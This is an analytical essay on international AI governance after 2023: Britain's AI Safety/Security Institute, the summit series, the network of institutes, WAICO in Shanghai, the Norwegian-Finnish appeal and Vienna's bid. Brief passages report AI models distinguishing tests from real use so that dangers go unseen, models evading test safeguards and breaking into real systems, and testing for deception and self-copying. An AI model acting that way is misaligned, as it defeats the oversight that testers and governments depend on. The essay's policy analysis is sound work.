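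Officials would have denied a quarrel whether or not there was one, so the documents are better evidence. The UK government's press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, announces a partnership between the British and American institutes and quotes Raimondo as saying that they would work "in lockstep". Governments seldom arrange such a partnership overnight, so the Americans most likely coordinated their institute with Britain but still wanted the publicity for themselves.

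The existence of the American institute mattered more to any future agency in London than the timing of its announcement. Most frontier companies were American, and under the testing plan their own government would be responsible for testing them, so Britain could expect to work with the American testers but not to replace them.

### Testing by permission

The British institute took over the taskforce's research team. The UK government's plan for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four priorities for testing: whether a model could help an attacker, for example in biological science or hacking; whether it could harm society through bias or manipulation; how easily someone could break its safeguards; and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself. The institute would also do research and pass information between companies and governments. Ministers promised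 to fund it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade if the need continued.

The UK government said the institute "is not a regulator". Its staff would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, and their tests had no pass mark. The staff depended on the companies for access to models, which the companies had pledged to provide but were not legally required to.

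OpenAI's post of May 2023 had called for an authority that could demand audits and restrict the use of a model. The institute's staff had the skills to examine a model but could not demand an audit or restrict the model's use. The institute was closer to the first stage of Sentinel, the laboratory that Blair and Hague had proposed, but there was no plan to turn the institute into a regulator within five years.

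The government's language had also changed. In June Sunak had wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. In the press release about the institute, the government looked forward to Britain becoming "the home of AI safety", without the word "regulation". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind praised the institute in the same release. Singapore agreed to collaborate on testing, while the German government was "interestedly taking notice".

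Early in 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) attributes the new name to a broader mandate covering both safety and security, but the 2023 plan already included both. The new name probably reflects a shift in emphasis towards weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In 2023 the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It now aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks.

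In July 2026 the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The department also took charge of AI strategy and AI adoption in the public sector, so it now both promotes the technology and employs the people who test it. This conflict is less serious because the testers cannot stop a release.

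The institute's scientists are still getting access to new models. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that they were evaluating the latest generation. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported him as saying that this followed work with leading developers and the US government. His mention of the US government suggests that Britain may now need more than the companies' consent to test American models.

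President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, ending the requirement that companies report their tests. That June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models by agreement with their developers, much as the British institute does.

### A different host each time

The summits have no permanent seat. The encyclopedia article *AI Safety Summit 2023* lists the hosts from Bletchley Park to Geneva, where governments are due to meet in 2027.

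| Date | Place | Name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration and testing plan |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | Plan to set thresholds for severe risks; network of institutes |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Statement that the United States and Britain did not sign |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Delhi Declaration, which the United States and China signed |

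A week before the Bletchley summit, the London research institute Chatham House argued in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) that it would be a sign of success if another AI power agreed to host the next summit, or if a country without its own AI capacity became a partner in hosting. The series has done well by this measure, since South Korea, France and India have all hosted later summits.

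A drawback of rotation is that each host sets its own agenda and no permanent staff track unfinished business. The delegates in Seoul took up the idea of risk thresholds from the 2023 list. The French widened the agenda to include investment and the public benefits of AI. The presumption that a model is dangerous until proven safe did not become a common rule. Britain, which had started the summit series, declined to sign the Paris statement because it thought the text was too vague on global governance and did too little to address national security.

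Dowden had told the General Assembly that even a yearly meeting would be too infrequent for a technology moving so fast. The gap between summits has since grown from six months to nine to twelve.

### The network of institutes

In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU that had agreed on the testing plan decided to link their institutes in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute uses it to share good practice with research bodies in the world's major economies, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, published in May 2026.

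The network resembles a standing organization more than anything else that came out of the summits, since it has members and continuing technical work. It could help produce the "shared standards" on testing that governments promised in 2023 to develop "in due course". But it has no authority over companies, and members can ignore its advice without losing their membership.

Pairs of allies cooperate more closely. In May 2026 Britain and Australia agreed that their institutes would share findings on what new models can do, and perhaps exchange staff. In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership from 2024. They will explore coordinated tests, work on common security standards, and pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*). Two allies can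 share secrets that they would keep from a larger group. A country with no institute and no such ally can use only what the others publish.

The summits, the network and the British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. The names of the Canadian and Australian institutes and the scientific report still include it.

### A report that recommends nothing

Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report that governments had agreed to at Bletchley. He and his fellow writers were to summarize existing research without recommending policies or regulations, and a panel that included representatives of the participating countries would advise them. The British institute housed the secretariat, which was the closest London came to hosting an international AI office.

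The result is the *International AI Safety Report*. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. In the second edition, Bengio and his colleagues warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers might miss dangerous abilities before release. This is a problem for the institutes, whose main work is testing. But governments don't have to respond to the report or change their rules because of it.

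The report does most of what people in spring 2023 wanted a scientific panel to do. The summits serve as a forum, and the institutes do some of the research that a joint laboratory would have done, although each country pays for and controls its own institute. Common standards are still at an early stage. Nobody took on the role of an international inspectorate, the part of the idea that had made the headlines.

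### First step or substitute

Defenders of the summit did not claim that it had created an agency. Cuéllar (2023), who attended, conceded in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that the British "didn't come close to solving every policy problem" with AI, but he saw the meeting as the beginning of a long process. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* was also favourable. Chatham House had expected no new regulatory framework, and thought the summit would succeed if governments reached a shared understanding of the major risks, learned more about AI and began a process that gave other countries a voice.

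The practical case for starting this way is that an international agency founded that autumn would have had to hire staff from the companies it inspected or wait for governments to train people. Britain had spent only four months building its testing team, which it called the first of its kind inside a G7 government. Clifford had made a related point before the summit in an article for PoliticsHome, which called for "international public sector capacity". The institutes have since provided some.

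*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the summit's outcome a "jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". GZERO Media described the declaration as a statement of intent without "teeth". These criticisms of the declaration are fair, but they leave out the institutes, which went on to test models.

A more serious criticism is that the voluntary arrangements took the place of something stronger. Governments could cite an institute and a summit when asked what they were doing, and the companies gained a public partner that could not stop a release. Many companies welcomed the institute on its first day, which may suggest that they wanted a weak body. But this is not proof, since OpenAI had asked for an inspectorate that May.

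The summit probably did not displace an agency, because there is little sign that one was within reach. The London plan relied on unnamed officials, no other government had publicly offered to join, and the United States was unwilling to give up its lead. After the summit, Gulf Times' *AI summit a start but global deal a distant hope* described a global plan for overseeing AI as still a long way off.

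The charge is more convincing when applied to the measures in the chair's summary. Delegates had already proposed binding rules and conditions for release, neither of which required a new organization. Governments made these proposals easy to lose by passing them on to the hosts of later summits. Menon warned at the time of "a triumph of style over substance" if Britain did not follow up with regulation.

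Some governments have since asked for more. On 21 September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that its supporters launched at the UN General Assembly. Three days earlier, a Canadian minister had gathered like-minded colleagues to discuss AI safety. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the same Assembly to make AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies.

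## How host, members and powers limit one another

In September 2026, Carney signed an appeal for governments to consider an international body that could help verify what AI developers do, but the appeal leaves open where the body would sit. Two months earlier, 29 states had signed the founding agreement of an AI organization in Shanghai, which has a seat and a growing list of members but no right to inspect anyone. The London plan of 2023 had a willing host but little in the way of members or powers.

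Three claims together suggest that a plan can gain in one respect only by losing in another: the choice of host affects which governments join, a wider membership weakens the powers governments will grant, and strong powers achieve little without the states where companies build frontier AI. All three are plausible, but the recent cases support some better than others.

### The broader-deeper trade-off

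Political scientists who study treaties call the tension between membership and powers the broader-deeper trade-off. A broad agreement has many members, and a deep one makes its members change their behaviour a great deal. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that reluctant states dilute an organization's rules if they are members from the start. A group that begins with the keenest states and admits others gradually should end up with deeper cooperation.

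Suppose five states are negotiating how many inspection visits a year each of them must accept. State A would accept up to 10, B up to 8, C up to 6, D up to 3 and E only 1. If one number has to apply to everybody and no state has to join, the rule can be no stricter than the most reluctant member allows:

visits per member = the lowest limit among the members

| Members | Visits to each under one rule | Total under one rule | Total if each accepts its own limit |
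|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| A, B, C and D | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| All five | 1 | 5 | 28 |

When C joins A and B, each member receives fewer visits, but the total rises slightly. When D and E join, the total falls, and with all five as members, the inspectors make fewer visits than they would have made to A alone.

Michael Gilligan (2004) replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* that this result depends on making every member adopt the same policy. If members may take on different obligations, as in the last column of the table, E's single visit does not reduce what the others accept, and the trade-off disappears. Nuclear safeguards work partly this way. Nearly all states without nuclear weapons accept the basic inspections, and most have also accepted the stricter Additional Protocol without waiting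 for the rest.

Gilligan's reply is convincing but limited, because separate obligations cannot make a reluctant state accept more. If D is the only one of the five with frontier AI companies, the 10 visits to A add little, and the whole agreement is about as useful as D's three visits alone. What a state accepts can also depend on its rivals. D might accept three visits only if its rival F, a sixth state, accepts three as well. D then accepts none until F joins, which raises the total by six. Between rivals, a broader agreement can therefore also be a deeper one, contrary to the trade-off between breadth and depth.

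### The organization in Shanghai

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not part of the UN (Caixin Global, 2026), although Guterres attended the ceremony.

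Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* has the most convenient full list of the founders. The website is best known for cars, but its list matches the regional counts from Reuters in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more states signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

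| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
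| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

None of the 37 signatories named in public accounts belongs to the G7, which is consistent with reports that no G7 country joined. On 9 November a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said there were 38 founding members but did not name them, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

Many more governments came to Shanghai than signed. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations at the conference that opened the next day. Thailand's prime minister spoke there, for example, but Thailand is not among the 37 signatories.

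### What WAICO may do

According to the legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras's (2026) article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match countries that need AI with countries that supply it, to help members build up their skills and equipment, and to align national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to encourage scientific cooperation and open-source AI, support AI governance work at the UN, and cooperate with other organizations.

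WAICO is not an inspectorate, because none of these tasks gives its staff a right to enter a data centre, demand a model or stop a release. Of the mandates discussed in 2023, WAICO's is closest to that of a forum that also works on standards and spreads the benefits of AI. It might count as an oversight body in the loosest sense, since one of its stated purposes is to address the risks of AI collectively.

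Magliveras thinks that WAICO could still produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That would make it a standard-setter of some weight.

The agreement sets up only a council and a secretariat. The council tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can pass a decision, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 votes could be enough. By this account, China, as host, has no veto or reserved seat and can be outvoted like any other member.

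China may have more influence through money. Members pay contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN postal agency, but WAICO may also accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves. Separately, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Members will probably find it awkward to outvote a host that pays for many of the benefits they joined to get.

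China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. The agreement needed two more ratifications to reach the three required for it to take effect. Magliveras worries about this low threshold because WAICO could begin work with three members and take decisions that suit two of them. The three would also write the council's rules of procedure and approve later applicants. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended starting with few members so that the rules could be strict, but WAICO's small start would mainly allow it to begin sooner.

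### The Norwegian and Finnish appeal

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal at the UN in New York on 21 September 2026. They were responding to a summer in which AI systems had evaded their tests' safeguards and broken into real computer systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

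Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, but the appeal's wording is more cautious. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing methods for national institutes to use. States would meet after a model crosses a threshold, but what they would do at the meeting is unspecified. The appeal contains no figure for any threshold and no penalty. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the appeal binds nobody and creates no agency.

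The first 22 signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among them. The United States and China were missing, as were Britain and France, which had each hosted an AI summit. Guterres welcomed the appeal and repeated its request for an institution almost word for word, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

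Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the appeal and the WAICO agreement. They evidently did not think joining a Chinese-led organization for cooperation ruled out a stricter body elsewhere.

### Vienna bids again

Finland and Norway held a follow-up meeting by video on 28 October. Nearly 30 countries attended, according to Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance*. At the meeting, Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary responsible for AI, offered Vienna as the seat of an AI centre that Kleine Zeitung's *Österreich will KI-Zentrum der Vereinten Nationen nach Wien holen* describes as "under the umbrella of the United Nations" (translated from German). Austria had not been among the appeal's first signatories.

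Austria's case rests on its experience as a host. Vienna is one of the UN's four headquarters cities, with New York, Geneva and Nairobi, and the only one in the European Union. It hosts the IAEA and the organization that monitors the ban on nuclear tests. Austria will also sit on the Security Council for two years from January 2027, which gives its diplomats more attention, though the Council does not decide where new institutions are based. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, praised the initiative when he met the chancellor, Christian Stocker. In the remarks quoted by Vindobona, he talks about international cooperation on AI safety and does not compare Vienna with other cities.

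The Austrians argue that they know how to host people who check other countries' technology, whereas the minister who recommended London in 2023 cited the AI companies nearby. The Austrian argument is stronger for an inspectorate than for a research laboratory.

Krone's *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna*, an Austrian newspaper report friendly to the bid, conceded that Geneva had the lead in AI. Geneva houses the UN's telecommunications agency and hosted the first UN dialogue on AI in July, and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in June 2027. Vindobona also cites Geneva's work on arms control and describes Switzerland as the more popular and trusted location. Austria can no longer argue, as it could in 1956, that Switzerland is outside the UN, because Switzerland joined in 2002.

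The September appeal asked governments only to explore the idea of an institution that reviews AI models. Krone overstated this when it reported that the appeal had asked for exactly what Vienna was offering. It also overstated the offer, because the Austrian government had not decided how large the centre would be or who would pay for it. The government planned to work out the tasks, structure and funding with UN agencies by 2027 and then submit the concept to the UN dialogue. UN members still disagreed about whether to create a new body or expand existing ones.

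### Four plans side by side

| Plan | Host | Members | Powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London authority, 2023 | Britain, as an idea that unnamed officials gave to the press | Never settled | "Modelled on the IAEA", with no details | Never formally proposed |
| WAICO | China (Shanghai) | 38 signatories by China's count; no G7 state among the 37 named | Cooperation, help with AI, alignment of standards; no inspection | Signed in July 2026; China ratified in November; two more ratifications needed at that point |
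| Institution in the Norwegian and Finnish appeal | None named | None yet; leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed first | Standards, verification and meetings about thresholds | A request to explore the idea |
| Austrian UN centre | Austria (Vienna), with Geneva as the main rival | Presumably open to UN members | Possibly testing and standards | An offer; the concept is due by 2027 |

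Only WAICO has a founding agreement. The other three are proposals at different stages, so comparing powers means comparing what 29 governments signed with what others hope for. Treating "verification" in an appeal as an existing power would be unfair to WAICO.

### The host and the sponsor

The G7 countries may have stayed out of WAICO because China sponsored it rather than because of where it is based, so their absence is weak evidence that the choice of host affects who joins. China proposed WAICO, invited the founders, promised the training and presented the organization as part of its foreign policy. Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

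Some governments may also have had no use for WAICO, which mainly offers help with skills and access to AI. Japan and Germany, for example, do not need Chinese training places. Magliveras thinks WAICO's promoters were never much concerned with Western states, several of which have their own rules. The EU has its AI Act, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, has an AI treaty that other countries can also sign. Canada and Japan signed it in 2025. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, although Magliveras writes that nobody has ratified it.

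An older case suggests that a headquarters in China would not by itself keep Western countries out. When China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing in 2015, Britain, Germany, France and Italy joined against American wishes, while the United States and Japan stayed out. The bank offered the four European countries business and some influence over where the money went, which apparently mattered more to them than its location. Relations between China and the West have worsened since, so the same four might not join today.

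The Norwegian and Finnish appeal helps to partly separate the two influences. It came from two small countries and named no host, but the United States and China did not sign it either, so the location cannot explain their absence. The United States probably declined because it generally rejects international authority over AI, which would apply to a body in Geneva as much as to one in Shanghai. China's reasons are harder to guess, because it has long supported a UN institution. It may dislike verification or prefer an organization it has already founded.

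But a host can also make joining easier. Six of the eight states that signed the WAICO agreement at the end of July did so through their ambassadors or other diplomats in China. In a capital with more than a hundred embassies, many states can sign without sending a minister, and London could have offered the same convenience.

The choice of host probably has a modest effect on membership, swaying governments that are undecided on other grounds. It matters more as the body's powers grow, because a state that would attend a conference in Shanghai or London might refuse to send its companies' models there. The London plan doesn't show how much the host matters, because Britain never invited any government to join. The founding of the IAEA is also weak evidence, since the United States would have preferred a city other than Vienna but joined because it wanted the agency.

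### Breadth and weak mandates

WAICO has many members and weak powers, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. But its weak powers seem to come from China's original proposal rather than from reluctant members watering down a stronger draft. China announced an organization for cooperation in 2025, before any other government had said it would join, and the agreement the members signed was also for cooperation. The weak mandate is consistent with two explanations. China may have chosen it to attract members, in which case the trade-off between membership and powers operated before the negotiations began, or China may simply have wanted no foreign inspectors in its own data centres.

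The 2023 Bletchley Park summit is a clearer test of the trade-off between broad membership and strong powers, because the same host sought different agreements from a large group and a smaller one within two days. The large group, which included China, agreed only on general principles, while the smaller group agreed to work on testing models before release. This supports the trade-off, although even the smaller group of friendly countries made nothing compulsory. Excluding countries may be necessary for strong powers in some cases, but it was not sufficient at Bletchley.

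On the evening of the WAICO signing, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said that China had promoted the organization together with "like-minded" countries (吳, 2026, *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理*, in Chinese). Sunak's government had used the same phrase for its summit. Both times the phrase helped to gather governments quickly, but those governments did not give an international body power over themselves. Countries that agree about the value of AI, or even about its dangers, may still object to being inspected.

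The appeal's signatories range from Iceland to Bahrain. The wording they accepted has stronger aims than WAICO's but makes a weaker commitment, since almost any government can agree to "explore" something. If the United States or China later negotiates over the same text, it will become clearer whether "verification" stays in it with a broader membership. So far, the appeal shows only that 20 countries, most of which have little frontier AI to verify, were willing to ask for verification.

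Narrowing the subject is another way to avoid the trade-off. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He listed systems for evaluation and verification as a separate area of cooperation. Separating them is sensible because verification is the hard part. Nearly every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspectorate because the parties have never agreed on one. A ban on AI-assisted weapons could easily end up the same way, with nearly universal membership but no inspections.

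Gilligan's remedy of giving different members different obligations would suit AI fairly well. Every state could report serious incidents, while only those with large data centres would announce training runs and admit testers. Small states would gain a voice while taking on few duties. But the few states with heavy duties would be outnumbered, and would probably demand extra votes or a veto in return. The IAEA made a bargain of this kind by giving the most advanced states nearly permanent seats on its board. WAICO has no equivalent, which is one more reason to doubt that its members could turn it into an inspectorate later.

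### Powers without the frontier states

The third claim is untested, because nobody has yet built an AI body that has strong powers but excludes the states that matter most. The reasoning behind it is strong for an inspectorate. Even with perfect inspectors, an agency made up of the 20 countries behind the appeal could inspect at most about a tenth of AI computing power, the share that Epoch AI found outside the United States and China. WAICO includes one of the two large AI powers but has no inspectors.

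Governments without frontier companies can still use access to their markets as leverage. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that importing states should shut out AI from countries that had failed an audit, and the European Commission's support for the appeal makes this somewhat more realistic. A group that included the EU could make independent tests a condition of sale. Companies that wanted European customers would then have a reason to accept testing, regardless of their own governments' views on international bodies.

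Like the certification plan, this would not cover models kept in their home country. The incidents that alarmed Støre and Stubb happened during testing, before any sale.

Other mandates depend much less on the United States and China taking part. The UN panel can assess the risks without US support. A testing centre could work by agreement with the companies, as Britain's institute does. Sam Altman told the same Security Council meeting that he wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast systems for reporting incidents. A body that offered these could be useful to developers whose governments did not join, but it could not compel those developers to take part, and their governments might forbid them to.

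The two leading states might also deal with each other directly. TNW reported in July that they were preparing their first official talks on AI under President Trump. An agreement between them could cover most of the world's AI computing without a headquarters or any other members. The appeal's signatories and WAICO's other founders would have no say in it, and would have to trust the two governments' account of what had been checked.

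### A neutral city, a UN centre or several offices

A neutral host gives governments one less reason to stay out. Vienna was acceptable to both sides of the Cold War in 1956, and today's candidates are again Vienna and Geneva. But a country that is neutral in war may not be neutral on AI. Austria has been in the EU since 1995 and applies the AI Act, which American companies and officials often criticize, so it would belong to one side in a dispute between the United States and the EU over AI rules. Geneva is outside the EU, which may be a more useful advantage than its many diplomats. Neither location would do much to win over a government that objects to the body's powers.

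A UN centre would have some practical benefits. Vienna and Geneva already have rules on immunity and visas for UN staff, and every state has a claim to take part. But a body can be based in a UN city without being under the UN. The IAEA works with the UN but has its own statute, budget and board, and is not part of the UN secretariat. An AI body could be equally independent and rent an office in the same complex. The Austrian government chose to tie its proposal closely to the UN and to send the concept to the UN dialogue, the forum that Kratsios attacked by name in February. That will please the governments that want a universal body, but it gives the United States another reason to refuse.

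Splitting the body between several countries would spread the advantages of hosting. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global. The IAEA has regional safeguards offices in Toronto and Tokyo, which shorten its inspectors' journeys. An AI body could keep its council in Geneva or Vienna and put testing teams near the main developers, so that they could examine a model without its weights leaving the country. If one host refused a visa, work at the other sites could continue.

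Each additional site would need its own headquarters agreement and protection against spies, and the teams would have to convince one another that they applied the same tests. A small organization might spend much of its budget on this. It would also depend on host governments for its most important work. A testing team in California could examine American models only with the US government's consent, and a team in Shanghai would need the Chinese government's consent to examine Chinese models.
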